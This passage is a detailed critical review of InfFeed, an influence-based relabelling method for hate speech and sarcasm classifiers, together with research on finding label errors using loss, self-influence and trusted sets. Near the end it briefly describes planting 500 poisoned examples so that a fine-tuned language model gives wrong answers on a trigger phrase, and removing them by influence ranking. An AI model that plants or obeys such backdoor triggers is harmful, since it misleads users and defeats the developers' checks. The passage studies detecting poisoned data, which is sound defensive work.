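For each size, they drew the training and validation data three times and kept the test set fixed. Each score in the main results is the average of nine runs across all three sizes.

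Three of the datasets have too few examples for the larger samples, so Banerjee and colleagues repeated randomly chosen examples in the voting set. This could distort the vote, because a tweet with several copies gets several votes. For example, the irony dataset has 3,000 tweets. If the other parts of the largest sample keep their full size, only 500 different tweets remain to fill the 7,500 places in the voting set, an average of 15 copies each. A shortlist of 100 neighbours would then contain about seven different tweets.

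### What the 4% refers to

The table gives the macro F1 scores. The plain model trains once on the voting and relabelling sets together. The two-stage model trains like InfFeed but keeps the original labels. The last column is the difference between InfFeed with weighted votes and the two-stage model, in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Plain | Two-stage, original labels | InfFeed, equal votes | InfFeed, weighted votes | Best earlier method | Effect of relabelling |
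|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, BERT | 0.622 | 0.637 | 0.648 | 0.653 | 0.623 | +1.6 |
| HateXplain, DistilBERT | 0.641 | 0.656 | 0.639 | 0.657 | 0.631 | +0.1 |
| Davidson, BERT | 0.765 | 0.770 | 0.784 | 0.799 | 0.786 | +2.9 |
| Davidson, DistilBERT | 0.746 | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.770 | 0.751 | +2.1 |
| WT-WT, BERT | 0.613 | 0.612 | 0.629 | 0.631 | 0.613 | +1.9 |
| WT-WT, DistilBERT | 0.612 | 0.616 | 0.617 | 0.622 | 0.603 | +0.6 |
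| Mohammad, BERT | 0.578 | 0.589 | 0.611 | 0.605 | 0.611 | +1.6 |
| Mohammad, DistilBERT | 0.588 | 0.599 | 0.603 | 0.605 | 0.572 | +0.6 |
| Van Hee, BERT | 0.683 | 0.691 | 0.709 | 0.701 | 0.709 | +1.0 |
| Van Hee, DistilBERT | 0.680 | 0.694 | 0.707 | 0.669 | 0.626 | −2.5 |
| iSarcasm, BERT | 0.603 | 0.588 | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.598 | +4.1 |
| iSarcasm, DistilBERT | 0.612 | 0.621 | 0.629 | 0.635 | 0.577 | +1.4 |

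Banerjee and colleagues advertise gains over "state-of-the-art baselines" of almost 4% for hate speech, 3.5% for stance, 3% for irony and 2% for sarcasm. They don't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The closest match is the largest gain over the plain model, in percentage points:

| Task | Advertised gain | Largest gain over the plain model, in points | The same gain as a relative increase |
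|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | almost 4% | 3.4 | 4.4% |
| Stance | 3.5% | 3.3 | 5.7% |
| Irony | 3% | 2.7 | 4.0% |
| Sarcasm | 2% | 2.6 | 4.3% |

A BERT classifier with ordinary fine-tuning is a sensible baseline, but it isn't the state of the art. The strongest earlier method in the comparison is usually that of Nazneen Rajani and co-workers (2020). It replaces some of the classifier's predictions with those of the nearest training examples, in the confidence ranges where the neighbours are more accurate. With BERT, it equals InfFeed's best score on both the Mohammad and Van Hee datasets. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge the tie on Mohammad but not the one on Van Hee, because their table marks GPT-4's 0.689 as the best irony baseline even though the 2020 method scored 0.709.

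On HateXplain and iSarcasm, the best earlier method was designed by Degan Hao and co-workers to find wrong labels in medical images, but its comparison with InfFeed is hard to interpret. For this method only, Banerjee and colleagues merged HateXplain's hateful and offensive classes, so it predicted two classes while InfFeed predicted three. They also randomly flipped 10% of the labels in both datasets before running it. The other two methods, UIDS and RDIA, use influence scores to drop or relabel training data. They scored far lower, but they used fixed BERT representations and couldn't fine-tune the network.

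### The effect of changing the labels

The two-stage model with the original labels is the most informative comparison, because it differs from InfFeed only in the labels. Averaged over the 12 dataset-model pairs, weighted InfFeed beats the plain model by 1.9 points. Two-stage training alone accounts for 0.7 points and relabelling for about 1.3. With equal votes, relabelling adds about 1.0.

Banerjee and colleagues write that they trained the first stage of this control on the relabelling set and then fine-tuned it on the same set. If so, the control was never trained on the voting set, which holds most of the data in the larger samples, and the comparison with InfFeed would be unfair. But this description is probably a mistake, since the control usually beats the plain model, which is unlikely for a model trained on a fraction of the data.

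The largest effect, 4.1 points for BERT on iSarcasm, is partly due to a weak control. Two-stage training lowered the score there by 1.5 points, one of only two rows where it did so, and InfFeed beats the plain model by only 2.6. The relabelling made no real difference for DistilBERT on HateXplain. For DistilBERT on irony, weighted votes lowered the score by 2.5 points, while equal votes raised it by 1.3. Both votes use the same influence scores, so the 3.8-point gap suggests that either the result depends heavily on how the votes are counted or the scores are noisy.

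With 500 test items and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 2 points. A paired comparison of two classifiers on the same items can be more sensitive, because only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If there are 40 such items, the standard error of the difference is about √40/500, or 1.3 points, compared with 2.9 points for two separate test sets. Averaging over nine runs reduces the noise from training, but not the error from having only 500 test items.

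Macro F1 is noisier still when a class is rare. A sample of 500 posts from the Davidson dataset should contain about 29 that are hate speech. Suppose a classifier labels 29 posts as hate speech and gets 12 right. If it correctly identifies one more hateful post, the F1 for that class rises from 0.414 to 0.441, which adds 0.9 points to macro F1. The 2.9-point gain for BERT on this dataset could come from identifying about three more hateful posts per run.

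Weighted InfFeed beats the two-stage control in 11 of the 12 rows, but the rows aren't independent, because the two models for each dataset share a task and probably the same test posts. If we average the two models and treat the six datasets as six observations, the mean gain is 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 2.6. The relabelling probably helped a little, but these results are also compatible with no effect.

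In their results table, Banerjee and colleagues mark several InfFeed scores as statistically significant but don't name the test or the score they compared them with. One marked score, 0.605 for BERT on the Mohammad dataset, is below the best earlier method's 0.611, so the comparison is probably with the plain model. That would show that the whole procedure beats ordinary training, but not that the label changes themselves improve predictions.

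Larger test sets would have reduced the uncertainty on the three large datasets without any new labelling, because even the largest sample left more than 10,000 labelled examples unused in each. Testing on 10,000 items instead of 500 would lower the standard error of the accuracy from 2 points to less than half a point.

Adding training data helped far more than relabelling did. On the Davidson and WT-WT datasets, InfFeed's score rose by close to 20% between the smallest and the largest sample.

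### When the vote can change a label

Whether the vote can correct a label depends on which examples count as influential. The simplest case uses only the gradients of the last layer and ignores curvature. This layer multiplies a list *h*, the network's representation of the text, by a matrix of weights to get a score for each class. It then turns these scores into probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for this matrix is the product of *h* and the prediction error *e*, which is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the labelled class. As Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, point out, the product of two such gradients splits into two factors. In this report's sign convention, the influence score is

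−(h · h′)(e · e′)

where *h* and *e* belong to the post whose label is in question, and *h*′ and *e*′ to the training post. The first factor measures how similar the texts look to the network, and the second how similar the two prediction errors are.

In a two-class task, *e* · *e*′ is positive when two posts have the same label, because their errors are in the same direction, and negative when their labels differ. Nearest neighbours normally have a positive *h* · *h*′, so those with the same label are helpful and those with the other label are harmful.

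For example, suppose the annotators labelled "I hate boomers" as normal, but the classifier gives hateful a probability of 0.8. The post has three neighbours in the voting set. Up to a constant, the size of each score is the similarity times 1 minus the probability of the label, for both posts:

| Neighbour | Label | Similarity | Probability of its label | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hateful | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.072 |
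| B | Hateful | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.128 |
| C | Normal | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.280 |

If only the most helpful neighbours vote, C is the only voter and the label stays normal. Hateful neighbours can't change it, however many there are, because they are all harmful and have no vote.

If the voters are instead the posts with the largest scores regardless of sign, the label can change. With equal votes, hateful wins by two to one. With votes weighted by the size of the score, normal wins by 0.28 to 0.20, because C has a large gradient as a result of the classifier fitting it badly. The error on the boomers post itself multiplies all three scores equally, so it doesn't affect the vote. This leaves a nearest-neighbour vote that gives extra weight to posts the classifier fits badly. Some of those posts will be informative borderline cases, but others will have wrong labels.

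Equal and weighted votes may differ most when a label is doubtful. Guo and colleagues found that when a model's prediction disagrees with the label, there tend to be a few very helpful training examples and many moderately harmful ones. The harmful examples can then win an equal vote because there are more of them, but lose a weighted vote because each has less influence.

Banerjee and colleagues' equations select the most helpful examples and measure the loss against the gold label. If their program follows these equations, the vote on a two-class task should nearly always confirm the existing label. Yet the reported effect of relabelling is largest on iSarcasm, their only two-class dataset. Either the program differs from the equations, or the labels changed for a reason this simple case leaves out, or the gain on iSarcasm has little to do with relabelling. The number of labels changed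 on each dataset would help show which explanation is right, but Banerjee and colleagues report only the overall average of about 5%.

#### Scoring against the predicted label

If the program measured the loss against the classifier's prediction instead of the gold label, the signs in the example would reverse. A and B would be helpful, C would be harmful, and the vote would change the label to hateful. In a two-class task, this version replaces the annotators' label with the classifier's prediction, which a developer could do without calculating any influence scores.

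#### A third class

With three classes, a neighbour can have a different label and still be helpful. Suppose two similar posts both get probabilities of 0.1 for hateful, 0.1 for normal and 0.8 for offensive, but the annotators labelled the first hateful and the second normal. The errors are (−0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, −0.9, 0.8), and their dot product is 0.46. Each post is helpful to the other because training on either one lowers the probability of offensive for both.

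The second post can therefore vote to change the first one's label from hateful to normal, although the classifier considers both labels equally unlikely. If a neighbour has the same probabilities but the annotators labelled it offensive, the classifier fits it well and its error is (0.1, 0.1, −0.2). The product of this error with the first post's is −0.24, so the neighbour is harmful and can't vote. The most helpful examples are least likely to propose the label that the classifier favours.

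A neighbour with the same label still has an advantage. If the second post were also labelled hateful, the product would be 1.46 instead of 0.46. So the vote also favours the existing label when there are three classes, but it can still change that label.

#### Curvature and deeper layers

InfFeed includes curvature, which can reverse the sign of the similarity. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, and two posts that look alike overall can point opposite ways along those directions. A training post with the other label can then be helpful, meaning that giving it more weight makes the classifier more confident in the target's existing label. Its own label would still count as a vote against that label, which makes it a poor example to use in the vote. Koh and Liang, for example, found that pictures of dogs helped a network recognise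 a fish, but those pictures would have counted as votes for "dog".

InfFeed also uses gradients from BERT's last three layers, not just the output layer. For two classes, this changes how the similarity is calculated but not the rest of the argument, because the loss depends on the parameters only through the difference between the two class scores. Researchers disagree about which layers give the best influence scores. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) recommends the first layer, arguing that the last one represents different examples too similarly and that their contributions to its weights largely cancel out. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes this reasoning and proves that including weights with high cancellation can improve the estimates.

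#### Evidence from other classifiers

Influential examples often share a label under some methods and seldom do under others. Garima and colleagues applied TracIn, which ignores curvature, to the last layer of a classifier that sorted Wikipedia articles into 14 classes. For an article about the Spanish politician Manuel Azaña, the three most helpful training articles they show are all about office holders, and the three most harmful are all about artists. They had removed training articles that the model misclassified, which tend to rank high for many unrelated inputs, whereas InfFeed keeps such examples.

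Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, measured how often the top-ranked training example belongs to the class that the model predicts for the test input. These are the averages over their experiments:

| Ranking method | Top example has the predicted class |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 37% |
| Product of gradients, no curvature | 70% |
| RelatIF | 78% |
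| Distance between last-layer representations | 88% |
| Product of gradients scaled to the same length | 99.6% |

The scores for the first three methods varied widely between experiments, but including the curvature made the top example's label much less predictable, and simple distance in the last layer did better than influence functions. A low score suggests that the labels of highly influential examples are weak evidence about the label of the test input. It doesn't prove that influence functions misidentify what shaped the prediction, because Hanawa and colleagues were looking for examples that seem convincing to users.

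InfFeed would change far more than 5% of the labels if its voters were this unpredictable. They are probably more predictable because the shortlist consists of the posts closest in the last layer, where neighbours usually share a class.

### Random flips and the missing control

To show that the influence scores matter, Banerjee and colleagues also trained a plain model after changing about 5% of the training labels at random. Its macro F1 was on average 15.5 points lower than with the original labels. For BERT on the Davidson dataset, macro F1 fell from 0.765 to 0.543.

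This drop is surprisingly large. When Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in a set of small photographs, each to the wrong class that the model scored highest, test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%. Rare classes explain part of the difference. If we change 5% of the labels in the Davidson dataset at random, splitting the changes evenly between the other two classes, about 580 posts are wrongly labelled hate speech, while roughly 1,360 keep that label correctly. About 30% of the hate speech labels are then wrong. But the drops are also large on the other datasets, including HateXplain, whose classes are nearly balanced. BERT lost 8 points there and DistilBERT lost 13.

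Random label changes are a weak baseline. Most gold labels are presumably reasonable, so changing them at random mostly adds errors. Leaving every label unchanged would do better, as would any rule that avoids changing clear cases.

The experiments lack an important control, a vote among the same 100 neighbours without influence scores. If K were 100, equal voting in InfFeed would be the same as this control, because every post on the shortlist would vote. For smaller K, the influence scores decide which neighbours vote, and only a direct comparison can show whether that improves the labels. Rajani and co-workers' method gives some indirect evidence, since it also uses neighbours, though to change predictions instead of training labels. With BERT, it matched or slightly beat InfFeed's equal votes on three of the six datasets and trailed on the other three, by 1.6 points on WT-WT, 3.7 on HateXplain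 and 10.8 on iSarcasm.

A second useful control would replace each label in the relabelling set with the first-stage classifier's prediction. If this did as well as InfFeed, the gain would come from making the labels more consistent with what the classifier had already learned.

### Changed labels and remaining errors

Banerjee and colleagues give eight examples where they say the vote corrected a wrong label. Five posts had their labels changed from normal to offensive or hate speech, including "make nazi scum lose their jobs", which was relabelled offensive. Another post was relabelled from hate speech to normal, although it contains an ethnic slur. Reasonable annotators could defend the original labels of both the post about Nazis and the one with the slur. None of the eight examples comes from the sarcasm dataset.

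They also sorted InfFeed's wrong predictions into five types, without giving the number of errors in each:

- **Slurs.** Posts with slurs appear in several classes, and the classifier sometimes mistakes a slur for hate speech. One example is a post about who listens to a particular musician.
- **One prominent feature.** A tweet about not focusing in an "#ADHD lecture" was classified as situational irony instead of another kind of verbal irony. The influential tweets had the same wrong label, though they had nothing else in common with it.
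- **Mixed targets.** A tweet praising Jeb Bush, where the task was to classify the stance towards Donald Trump, was influenced by a tweet whose target was Hillary Clinton.
- **Surface similarity.** A tweet thanking someone for being entertaining at a book signing, whose writer had also caught a flight, was influenced by tweets that mentioned entertainment or flights.
- **Wrong gold labels.** A mislabelled post in the voting set can pass its label on to others.

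Letting only tweets about the same target vote would be a simple fix for the mixed targets. Surface similarity is harder to fix because the shortlist selects for it. The last type, wrong gold labels, depends on who decides that a label is wrong. As an example, Banerjee and colleagues give a HateXplain post that they would label offensive but the annotators labelled hate speech. This may be a difference in judgement rather than a mistake.

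### The comparison with GPT-4

Banerjee and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to classify the test posts without showing them any labelled examples. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on most datasets. InfFeed's best score was higher than GPT-4's by 1.0 point on the Mohammad dataset, 1.3 on HateXplain, 2.0 on irony, 2.9 on Davidson and 9.4 on iSarcasm.

Both language models in this comparison are several generations old, so the scores don't show whether a small classifier trained on relabelled data would still beat a current language model. The comparison was also uneven, because InfFeed's classifiers could learn from 1,800 to 9,000 labelled examples how the annotators separated categories such as hateful and offensive, while GPT-4 was given no such examples. A lower score for GPT-4 may therefore partly reflect a different but defensible use of the categories. A fairer test would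 give a current language model some of the same training examples and compare it with InfFeed and the two-stage control on a larger test set. No one appears to have independently replicated InfFeed's own results.

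## Does influence find the labels that people should check?

Checking examples in order of influence score usually finds deliberately flipped labels far faster than checking at random. It doesn't clearly beat ranking examples by loss (how badly the model fits their labels), which takes much less compute. Influence did better than loss on spam email and worse on time series. Human errors are harder to find than random flips, and the best evidence on finding them comes from loss ranking.

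All these methods are more cautious than InfFeed's automatic votes, because they use the scores only to pick which posts to check, and a person decides the label.

### Flipped labels in a spam filter

Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 emails, then trained a logistic regression model to recognise spam from the words in each email. They simulated a person checking the emails in order of influence, in order of training loss, or in random order, and correcting every flipped label. Over 40 repeats with different flipped emails, the simulated person found the flipped labels soonest when checking by influence, and accuracy on 1,035 test emails also rose fastest.

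The influence list used self-influence, the estimated effect of a training example on the model's loss on that same example:

self-influence = −∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

If the loss curves upwards in every direction, giving an example more weight can't raise its own loss, so self-influence is never positive. The examples with the most negative scores are suspected of having wrong labels, because removing one would sharply raise the loss on it, which suggests that the rest of the training data supports a different label.

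For logistic regression with two classes, self-influence simplifies to

−(1 − p)² · xᵀ H⁻¹ x

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the example's label. The loss depends only on *p*, while self-influence also depends on the last factor, which measures how unusual the text is. Suppose the model gives one post's label a probability of 0.1 and another's 0.4, and the last factor is 1 for the first post and 4 for the second. The losses are 2.3 and 0.9, so loss ranking puts the first post higher. The self-influence scores are −0.81 and −1.44, so self-influence puts the second post higher.

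Checking the labels of unusual posts could help, because few other posts counteract a wrong label on an unusual one. It could also waste an annotator's time on unusual posts whose labels are correct.

Both rankings can miss a wrong label that the model has memorised, because the loss and the gradient both approach zero as *p* approaches 1. Developers can avoid this problem by scoring each post with a model that didn't train on it.

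### Harm to a trusted set

Another approach requires a small set of examples whose labels the developers trust. They calculate each training example's average influence on the loss over this set and check the most harmful examples first. These examples have large positive scores, whereas the ones to check first with self-influence have large negative scores.

Ko, Kang and colleagues note in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) that the trusted set is usually less than 1% of the size of the training set. For 15,000 training posts, that means fewer than 150 trusted ones. If 6% of posts are hate speech, as in the Davidson dataset, the trusted set would contain at most about nine hate speech posts.

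A trusted set can expose errors that self-influence and loss ranking miss. If annotators give nearly all posts of one kind the same wrong label, the model learns to predict that label, so none of the posts stands out for high loss or self-influence. Trusted posts of the same kind would reveal the problem. Using a trusted set also takes less computation with an iterative solver such as LiSSA, because developers can average the trusted gradients and run the solver once, while self-influence requires a separate run for every training example.

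Ko and colleagues found a further shortcut. The Hessian is symmetric, so swapping the training and test examples in the influence formula doesn't change the score. Developers can therefore briefly train the model on the trusted set and see which training posts' losses rise, instead of calculating how each training post affects the trusted set. This requires gradients only for the trusted posts, plus two forward runs for each training post. For one image model, computing a gradient took up to 11 times as long as a forward run.

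A test of the idea used a small convolutional network and groups of photographs with different shares of wrong labels. It compared how removing a group from the training data changed the network's results on clean test images with how training on those test images changed its results on the group. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.88.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, ranked training images by the average harm they did to the model's predictions on test images it misclassified. They first tried this on handwritten 4s and 9s from MNIST, after relabelling 20% of the 9s (about 1,190 images) as 4s. At one threshold, this method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones, so a person checking the flagged images would find about 1,070 wrong labels and about 40 correct ones.

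Wrong labels were much harder to find in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels to negative. Images with flipped labels still tended to have higher scores, but so did many correctly labelled images. For the misclassified X-ray they show, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. If the two classes were about equal in size, about 10% of all labels were flipped, and ten images picked at random would include three or more with flipped labels about 7% of the time.

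They suggest that the model may not have learned the task fully, and that calculating curvature only for the last layer may have made the scores less reliable. They didn't compare influence with loss ranking on either task.

### InfFeed's re-annotation experiment

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether influence can reduce the cost of adding new labelled data. In their second experiment, people check only selected labels produced by a model:

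1. Train BERT on half of the training data, using the gold labels.
2. Let this model label the other half, called the pool here. These are silver labels.
3. Train a fresh model on the pool with its silver labels.
4. For each validation post, find the most influential posts in the pool. Ask people to check those with negative scores and correct them if necessary.
5. Retrain on the corrected pool and repeat the check until no posts with negative scores remain.

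On HateXplain, accuracy rose from 61% to 65% after 17 corrections, compared with 67% when the whole pool had gold labels. The table gives the results for all six datasets. Banerjee and colleagues don't say which of their three sample sizes they used, so the pool could have had 900, 2,500 or 4,500 posts. The last two columns therefore give the re-annotated share for the smallest and largest possible pools.

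| Dataset | Silver labels | After re-annotation | All gold labels | Posts re-annotated | Share of 900 | Share of 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 61% | 65% | 67% | 17 | 1.9% | 0.38% |
| Davidson | 74% | 75% | 77% | 21 | 2.3% | 0.47% |
| WT-WT | 57% | 60% | 61.5% | 9 | 1.0% | 0.20% |
| Mohammad | 46% | 48% | 55% | 17 | 1.9% | 0.38% |
| Van Hee | 66% | 67% | 70% | 11 | 1.2% | 0.24% |
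| iSarcasm | 59% | 59% | 61% | 7 | 0.8% | 0.16% |

Banerjee and colleagues write that about 1 in 1,000 posts needed correction, but even with the largest pool the share was between 1 in 640 and 1 in 210. They also write that the results came very close to those with gold labels. The corrections closed two-thirds of the gap to the gold-label results on HateXplain and WT-WT, but a third or less on the other four datasets and none of it on iSarcasm.

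The number of re-annotated posts may also understate the work, because it may include only the posts whose labels people changed. They had to read every flagged post, even when they saw no need to change its label, so the savings depend on how many posts they read.

The gain on HateXplain is surprisingly large for 17 corrections. The model that produced the silver labels had trained on as many gold labels as the model that scored 67%, so it was probably about as accurate. If so, about a third of the silver labels were wrong, which is 300 in a pool of 900 or 1,500 in a pool of 4,500. Correcting 17 would leave at least 94% of the errors in place.

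A gain of 4 points on 500 test items is 20 more correct predictions, which is more than one for each corrected label. A few very influential posts could have this effect, but so could chance differences between training runs. If two runs disagreed on 100 test items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 2 points. Banerjee and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs for this experiment.

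The figures may be macro F1 scores rather than accuracy. About 83% of the tweets in iSarcasm are not sarcastic, so a classifier that labelled every tweet as not sarcastic would be about 83% accurate, well above the 61% reported with gold labels. All six rows look more like the macro F1 scores in Banerjee and colleagues' main results. If they are macro F1 scores, a few predictions on a rare class could account for some of the smaller gains.

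The comparison also omits a developer's most obvious alternative, which is to keep using the first model. That model probably scores about 67% on HateXplain, slightly more than the model trained on the corrected pool. A useful test would be to train on the gold half and the pool together, then measure how much the corrections add.

It also isn't clear which posts people checked, because Banerjee and colleagues use the sign of the scores inconsistently. In their formula, negative scores mark helpful posts, which would mean people checked the posts that helped most. The procedure makes more sense if negative scores marked harmful posts. Either way, the stopping rule is hard to reconcile with so few corrections, because most validation posts should have some influential examples with negative scores.

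The experiment doesn't compare influence with random selection or with ranking by loss. On HateXplain, a person who checked 17 random posts would probably find about six wrong labels. A stronger comparison would be to check the 17 posts whose silver labels the fresh model fits worst, or the 17 on which the labelling model was least confident. Without these comparisons, the results can't show that influence chose better posts than a method that needs less computation would have.

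### Sorting by loss instead

In *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data* (2020), Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues compared influence with loss ranking on three time-series datasets: artificial signals with anomalies, pen movements of handwritten characters, and engine recordings. They flipped some labels, trained neural networks, and measured how many flips a person would find by checking part of the data.

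The table compares loss ranking with the best of six influence rankings in each case. The six rankings used the highest, lowest or absolute scores, calculated either for each class separately or for all classes together. The share of data checked equals the share of flipped labels, so a perfect ranking would find 100% of them.

| Data | Labels flipped | Found by best influence ranking | Found by loss ranking |
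|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 10% | 84% | 94% |
| Anomalies | 25% | 90% | 97% |
| Characters | 10% | 81% | 88% |
| Characters | 25% | 71% | 95% |
| Engine recordings | 10% | 46% | 71% |
| Engine recordings | 25% | 58% | 75% |

Loss ranking did better every time, even though we gave influence an advantage by choosing the best of its six rankings with hindsight. A developer wouldn't know in advance which one to use. For example, checking the highest scores worked well for the anomalies but found only 9% of the flips in the engine recordings with 10% flipped. Loss ranking also needed almost no extra computation, because evaluating the model already produces the losses, while the influence calculation was very slow.

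Influence had a clear lead in only one setting, where half the anomaly labels were flipped and the model was 17% accurate on a two-class task. Checking half the data found 83% of the flips with two influence rankings and 17% with the loss ranking. But the model had learned the labels backwards, so the correct labels had high losses. Checking the half with the lowest losses would also have found 83%.

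These results don't directly contradict the spam test. Mercier and colleagues classified training examples as helpful or harmful to other predictions instead of using self-influence, and they used neural networks, where influence estimates are often less accurate than for logistic regression. They also note that the ranking that finds the most errors won't necessarily improve the model most, since some errors do more damage than others. Combining influence with the loss helped slightly. For the handwritten characters with 10% of labels flipped, adding one of the influence rankings raised the share of flipped labels found from 88% to 90%.

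Zhu and Cangelosi prefer self-influence to loss because, they argue, it shows how the model treats each example in relation to the rest of the data. They changed 10% of the labels in several image datasets, and self-influence detected many of the changes. It also found doubtful labels in the original MNIST digits, where they had changed nothing. Of the 20 digits with the strongest self-influence, they judged 16 to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous, including some labelled 3 that looked more like an 8. But they report no comparison with ranking by loss, which might well have found the same digits.

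### What the influence score measures

Influence methods often disagree about which examples matter. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that this is often because the methods answer different questions, even if each answers its own accurately. They describe an influence question by three choices:

- **The behaviour** is the quantity we measure, such as the loss on "I hate boomers" or the model's score for the hateful class.
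- **The intervention** is the change we make to a training example, such as removing it or giving it more weight.
- **The training process** is how the model responds, for example by taking one training step or retraining from scratch.

Influence is then the average change in the behaviour:

influence = E[ B(q, θ′) − B(q, θ) ]

Here *q* is the input of interest, *B* is the behaviour, θ stands for the original parameters and θ′ for the parameters after the intervention and the training process. The average covers any randomness in training. Familiar methods differ mainly in the last two choices:

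| Method | Usual behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Loss | More weight | One step |
| TracIn | Loss | More weight | Steps added up over the training run |
| Influence function | Loss | Very slightly more weight | Move to the new minimum nearby |
| Leave-one-out retraining | Any | Removal | Retrain |

Li and colleagues separate two reasons why methods disagree. Specification mismatch means that the methods are based on different choices, while approximation error means that a method estimates its own quantity inaccurately. If a method was designed to predict something other than retraining, we can't distinguish the two by testing it against retraining. Bae and colleagues made a similar point earlier by showing that influence functions predict the PBRF better than they predict retraining.

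#### Changing one choice at a time

The controlled tests used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. This model's loss has a single minimum, so Li and colleagues could calculate the effects accurately. They repeated the tests with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the results are less certain because the loss can have many minima.

They compared rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. A logit is the model's score for a class before the model converts its scores into probabilities. The hard margin is the logit for the correct class minus the highest logit for any other class, and the soft margin compares the correct class with all the others together.

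| Choice | Comparison | τ, FashionMNIST | τ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.96 | 0.97 |
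| Training process | One step and influence function | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Soft margin always falls when loss rises, and Li and colleagues adjusted the signs to match, so the two give identical rankings. Switching from loss to logit reversed the order of about 30% of the pairs on FashionMNIST.

In the last row, the overall rankings from a single training step and from the influence function were almost unrelated. But they agreed more at the top, which is the only part that matters for checking labels. The top 5% of the two FashionMNIST lists had 38% of their examples in common, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

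Li and colleagues then kept all three choices fixed and compared approximate scores with more exact ones. The rankings agreed less as the training step or the extra weight grew, as expected of a linear estimate. The logit was an exception for single training steps, because in logistic regression it is linear in the parameters.

#### Finding wrong labels in CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues next tested whether these choices affect the detection of wrong labels. They trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with 20% of the labels changed at random in the main test. Another 5,000 photographs with correct labels formed the trusted set, which is much larger relative to the training data than the usual 1%. They ranked the training images by estimated harm to the model's performance on the trusted set, using three methods and three behaviours.

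The first number in each cell is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over the whole ranking and is about 0.20 for a random order. The second is the share of wrong labels among the 4,500 highest-ranked images.

| Method | Loss | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.40 / 51% | 0.35 / 39% | 0.40 / 51% |
| TracIn | 0.35 / 54% | 0.60 / 83% | 0.47 / 70% |
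| Influence function (LiSSA) | 0.54 / 65% | 0.42 / 49% | 0.59 / 78% |

When the behaviour being explained is the loss, which most studies use, the influence function has by far the highest AUPRC and TracIn has the lowest. TracIn has the highest when the behaviour is the logit, so a researcher who tested only one behaviour could draw the wrong conclusion about which method finds more wrong labels.

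The best choice also depends on how many labels people can check. Gradient similarity with the logit had the lowest share of wrong labels among the top 4,500 images, but 99.5% of its top 450 had wrong labels, so it would be ideal if people could check only a few hundred.

TracIn did best with the logit at every error rate from 5% to 40% and on all four networks tested. The influence function was less consistent. With the loss, its AUPRC was 0.54 on ResNet-18 but only 0.24 on MobileNetV2, barely better than a random order.

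Removing the top 10% of images and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 points for TracIn with the logit, 1.1 points for TracIn with the loss, and 2.2 points for the influence function with the hard margin. Removing a random 1% of the images lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but removing a random 10% lowered it by only 1.7. Training noise must therefore be considerable, so small differences in these results mean little.

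The detection test doesn't compare trusted-set methods with ranking examples by loss or by self-influence. It shows how to improve these methods, but not whether they are worth the extra computation.

#### Different behaviours find different errors

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on 5,000 science questions with explanations and answers. They gave 500 of them a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation from a different question. When the behaviour was the logit or margin of the answer, the AUPRC for finding wrong answers ranged from 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the method. When the behaviour was the loss on the explanation, the AUPRC was at most 0.13, close to chance. The explanation loss worked better for finding mismatched explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.60 with the explanation loss and 0.24 with the answer margin.

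Another test used 500 planted examples that taught the model to give a wrong answer when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. It did so on 81% of the test questions with that phrase and context. Removing the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest using the answer logit cut the rate to 5%, about as low as removing all the planted examples did.

For a hate speech classifier, this means deciding which mistakes matter before calculating any scores. Developers who want to find posts wrongly labelled hateful could, for example, measure influence on the hateful logit for trusted normal posts. Li and colleagues advise trying several behaviours with each method. To do that, developers need some label errors they already know about, and the easiest way to get them is to flip labels at random.

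### Errors that people make

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) found in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* that randomly flipped labels are a poor substitute for human errors. They created more realistic errors from disagreements between annotators. In one method, they chose an annotator at random, replaced the final labels with that person's labels wherever the two differed, and repeated this with other annotators until 5% of the labels were wrong.

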